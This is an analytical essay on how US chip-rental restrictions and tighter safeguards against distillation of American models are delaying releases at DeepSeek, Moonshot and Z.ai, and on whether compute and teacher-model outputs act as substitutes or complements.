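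DeepSeek launched an upgraded model, V4.1-Flash 1017, on 17 October, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the following week. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relays a press report that both models benefited from distilling OpenAI's Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) adds that this happened after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If the reports are right, the two companies replaced one American teacher model with another. Their releases therefore show what happens when a developer loses its preferred teacher but can still use another, and leave open how it would fare with none.

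### Delays at three companies

The most detailed account of the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November that relies on people familiar with the matter. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives an internal estimate from October for DeepSeek. Parekh includes the same estimate among details from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

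| Company | What it loses | What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Some outputs | Release of GLM-5.5 | November 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Z.ai | Rented chips as well | Release of GLM-5.5 | End of 2026 | Early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | All rented chips abroad | Time between major releases | 6 months | 12 months or more |
| DeepSeek | All distillation | Lag behind American models | 3 to 6 months | 9 months |

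Z.ai is the only company for which a source separates the effects of the output and chip restrictions on one model, GLM-5.5. One person told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were partly why the model was late, and that the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the safeguards contributed to a delay of a month or two, and the chip rule could add up to three months, or more. But GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5, and a model that much larger could easily run a month late for ordinary engineering reasons.

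Chips would matter partly because of the model's size. If GLM-5.5 uses as many parameters per token as Kimi K3, a model of about the same size, and trains on as much text as GLM-5, then training it at the speed of V3's pretraining would take about 14 million H800-hours. The 758 H100s that a Chinese company can rent without a licence would take more than two years to provide that many hours.

It is less clear why Z.ai would need chips abroad, since a Hugging Face article on GLM-5 cites a Reuters report that the company trained that model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Z.ai may need more chips than it can get in China. It may also serve customers from data centres abroad, in which case losing those data centres would force it to serve those customers with domestic chips it had wanted for training.

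Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, with K2.5 in between, so a six-month interval between releases fits its record. According to Parekh's summary, data centres outside China provided the vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips and were vital in training K3. If each release took a fixed amount of chip time, losing half of the company's chips would double the interval, and losing 80% would stretch it to 30 months. A forecast of 12 months or more may therefore mean that Moonshot expects to replace some of the chips or build smaller models, or that much of the six months goes on work that doesn't depend on chips.

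Moonshot evidently doesn't expect Chinese chips to make up for the whole loss soon. In July, the newsletter Tech Buzz China Insider argued that China could now train frontier models on largely domestic technology. Both could be right, because Chinese chips may be good enough to train such a model but too scarce for Moonshot to train one on schedule.

Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week the United States announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A B300, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $7.72 an hour to rent at the end of October, according to an index that The Business Times quotes. At that price, $150 million would have bought 19 million chip-hours, enough to rent about 2,200 B300s for one year or about 740 for three. Even 740 is more than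 twice the number a company can rent without a licence.

By peak arithmetic speed, 19 million B300-hours equal about 44 million H800-hours, which is 16 times the speculative estimate for all of K3's reinforcement learning. Moonshot wanted most of these chips for pretraining, experiments or customers, unless it planned to increase its reinforcement learning enormously.

DeepSeek's estimate covers only the restriction on outputs, because its researchers made it before the United States announced the chip rule. The two summaries differ on whose lag it describes. Parekh says it is the gap between the best American and Chinese models, while The News International says it is DeepSeek's own lag. If another Chinese company did better, DeepSeek could fall further behind without the national gap growing.

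A nine-month lag would also be fairly normal by past standards. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The nine-month estimate starts from an unusually small gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been more pessimistic than his researchers. He put China's lag at 6 to 18 months and blamed limited computing power rather than a lack of talent, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026).

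### Landlords leave before the deadline

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but some owners did not wait. On 3 December, ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that the data-centre company DayOne was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the Singaporean company Megaspeed. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, enough for at most 25,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power in the smuggling case described earlier, or about 2.5% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese rentals abroad.

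The rule may not have been the main reason for DayOne's decision. The company made it after the United States had put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). But ChinaTechNews reports that data-centre owners in general are looking more closely at tenants like Megaspeed, many of which provide computing power to Chinese customers.

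The rental market also suggests that Asian data centres are losing Chinese demand. The Business Times reports that they are sounding out American clients to replace it, and that the price of renting a B300 fell by 7% in November, to $7.19 an hour. The search for new clients is stronger evidence than the price fall, because rental prices move for many reasons, and the owners would have had less reason to look for other clients if they had expected licences for their Chinese customers.

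### Comparing a lag with a release interval

DeepSeek's researchers estimated a lag and people at Moonshot estimated a release interval, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly, but a longer interval between releases can increase the average lag. Suppose a developer's new models always match the American frontier of four months earlier, and that the frontier advances steadily. With six months between releases, the developer's lag grows from 4 months on release day to 10 just before the next release, and averages 7. With a year between releases, it grows from 4 months to 16 and averages 10.

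Doubling the interval adds three months to the average lag, even if the new models are no worse when they appear. DeepSeek's researchers expected the loss of distillation to add three to six months. On these figures, losing overseas chips would set Moonshot back about as much as losing outputs would set DeepSeek back. Smaller releases such as K3.1 Pro would reduce the effect on Moonshot. The national gap would also grow less than Moonshot's, because other Chinese developers release models between Moonshot's releases.

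The timing makes it hard to separate the effects of the two measures. Developers can still train on answers they collected before September, so the safeguards do much of their harm later, when the chip rule is also in force. The supply of chips also changed in other ways. According to Parekh, Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, and The News International reports that it also halted server shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia. By early December the rule had mainly stopped Chinese developers from adding chips, and had probably taken away few that they were already using.

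The unnamed sources may have had reasons to overstate the effects. An employee of a company whose model is late would rather blame Washington or OpenAI than the company's engineers. Chinese developers that want Beijing to allow more imports also benefit from talk of a crisis. The forecasts are still more useful than general complaints about chips, because they include dates and numbers that readers can check against the next releases.

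### Substitutes or complements

In training a model to reason, chips can partly make up for a lack of a teacher model's outputs, because the model can use them to find solutions by repeated attempts. But chips and outputs can also be complements, each more useful when the developer has plenty of the other. Learning from a teacher at scale takes chips too, and good examples at the start mean that fewer of the later attempts are wasted.

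Compute and a teacher's outputs can be both substitutes and complements. In the earlier toy example, a developer with 16 units of compute and 64 of outputs gets a result of 36. Without the outputs, it would need nine times as much compute to reach 36, so the two are substitutes. But 20 more units of compute raise the result by 13 with the outputs and by only 5 without them, so they are also complements. Losing a teacher can therefore increase the number of chips a developer needs while reducing what each extra chip achieves.

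DeepSeek's estimate of a three- to six-month lag gives a rough idea of how many more chips it would need to make up for the loss of distillation. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a three-month lag corresponds to twice as much compute and a six-month lag to four times as much. This range agrees with Epoch AI's guess that a stronger model's outputs make compute several times more effective. Neither figure is a measurement, and the calculation assumes that more compute can replace the outputs at all.

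Before November, a developer with enough money could have tried to rent that much extra compute abroad, but it would still have been far behind the leaders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The two readings lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Mainly substitutes | Mainly complements | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
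| Outputs become scarcer | Developers want more chips | Developers want fewer chips | Some found another teacher; Moonshot had a large chip deal until the rule |
| Chips become scarcer | Developers distil more | Developers distil less | Distillation spread under the export controls |
| One developer has more chips than the others | It uses a teacher less | It uses a teacher more | Alibaba used Claude most |

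The second row is the best evidence for substitution. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs as China tries to offset tighter limits on chips. Another edition, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), adds that these uses could make the chip controls less effective. Developers might have distilled more anyway as American models improved, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chip shortage makes a teacher less useful.

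Alibaba's use of Claude suggests that outputs do more than make up for missing chips. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba sent Claude about 1.6 million requests a day between May and July, compared with 0.25 million for Moonshot, even though its large cloud business should have left it with the least need to replace missing chips. However, Alibaba also trains more models than the others, so its higher request count may just reflect its scale.

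The first row is the most direct test of whether developers who lose a teacher model become short of chips instead, but its evidence is the weakest. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's model, which was the cheapest replacement if they could get it. Moonshot's Indonesian deal would fit the prediction that developers who lose a teacher look for more chips, but the company may have planned it well before September, and it had many other reasons to expand.

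GLM-5.5 is consistent with either reading. Z.ai may have needed more reinforcement learning because it had fewer solutions from a teacher model, and then lost the chips it needed for that. Or a model of that size may need both a good teacher and a lot of compute, so a shortage of either delays it.

The months up to February are a better test of whether model outputs and chips are mainly substitutes. If they are, Chinese developers should try to distil American models more often as they lose access to rented chips. Anthropic and OpenAI can count those attempts, though better safeguards could also change the number.

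### A smaller model instead

Z.ai found a partial way around both restrictions. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If so, the design had the same effect as making the model roughly three to four times larger. DeepSeek's estimate suggests that a teacher model multiplies the effect of compute by a similar factor.

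Z.ai made the claim while its flagship was late, so it had a reason to present the smaller model as a worthy replacement. GLM-5.4 may also have benefited from answers that Z.ai had collected from Claude earlier in the year. If so, its success would show only how to manage with fewer chips when a teacher model is available.

The release makes it clearer which models the restrictions delay. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 22 June and GLM-5.3 by August, and it kept updating a model of roughly the same size in the autumn while the much larger one was delayed. A better design lowers the compute needed for a given level of ability, but Z.ai evidently still wants to go beyond that level. It therefore still needs the larger model, where it can probably use the same design.

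### Homegrown and US-derived capability

The same evidence also bears on whether American developers could slow down without Chinese ones overtaking them. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that this question can't be answered from Chinese models' current lag. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced models to leave more time for work on safety and security. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies did this without an agreement with China.

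Tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese models' capabilities into a homegrown part and a US-derived part. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, people returning from the United States, and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work. Chinese progress should slow when American progress does if most of the capability is US-derived, but Chinese developers could catch up if most of it is homegrown. They pay particular attention to distillation because they think it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

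Such a division is hard to defend when the inputs interact, because the shares then don't add up to 100%. In the same toy example, removing the outputs lowers the result from 36 to 4, which suggests that 89% is US-derived. Removing the compute lowers it to 16, which suggests that 56% is homegrown, for a total of 144%. How much a developer gains from its teacher depends on what else it has, and it would also look for replacements if it lost the teacher.

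The origin of a capability is also often unclear. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The essay *America First* credits Chinese developers with several techniques now central to American models. Some of what a Chinese company learns from an American model may therefore have started in China.

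In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, written in August, Lambert was puzzled that American companies couldn't pull away despite their commanding lead in resources. He noted that distillation was the common explanation but did not consider it the major factor. If he is right, stopping distillation would add less to the American lead than tilmanr and Schaeffer hope.

These objections apply less to their question about pacing than to the division, because the question can be answered without assigning shares. A teacher model that stops improving can still help a student model catch up, but it is much less help in overtaking. *America First* similarly concludes that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably also slow open models elsewhere.

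DeepSeek's researchers estimated a lag of nine months without distillation, but the reports don't cover how fast Chinese models would improve after that. If they improved at the rate American models do now, an American pause of more than nine months would let them catch up. If Chinese developers also had fewer chips and their progress slowed as a result, the pause could last longer before they caught up.
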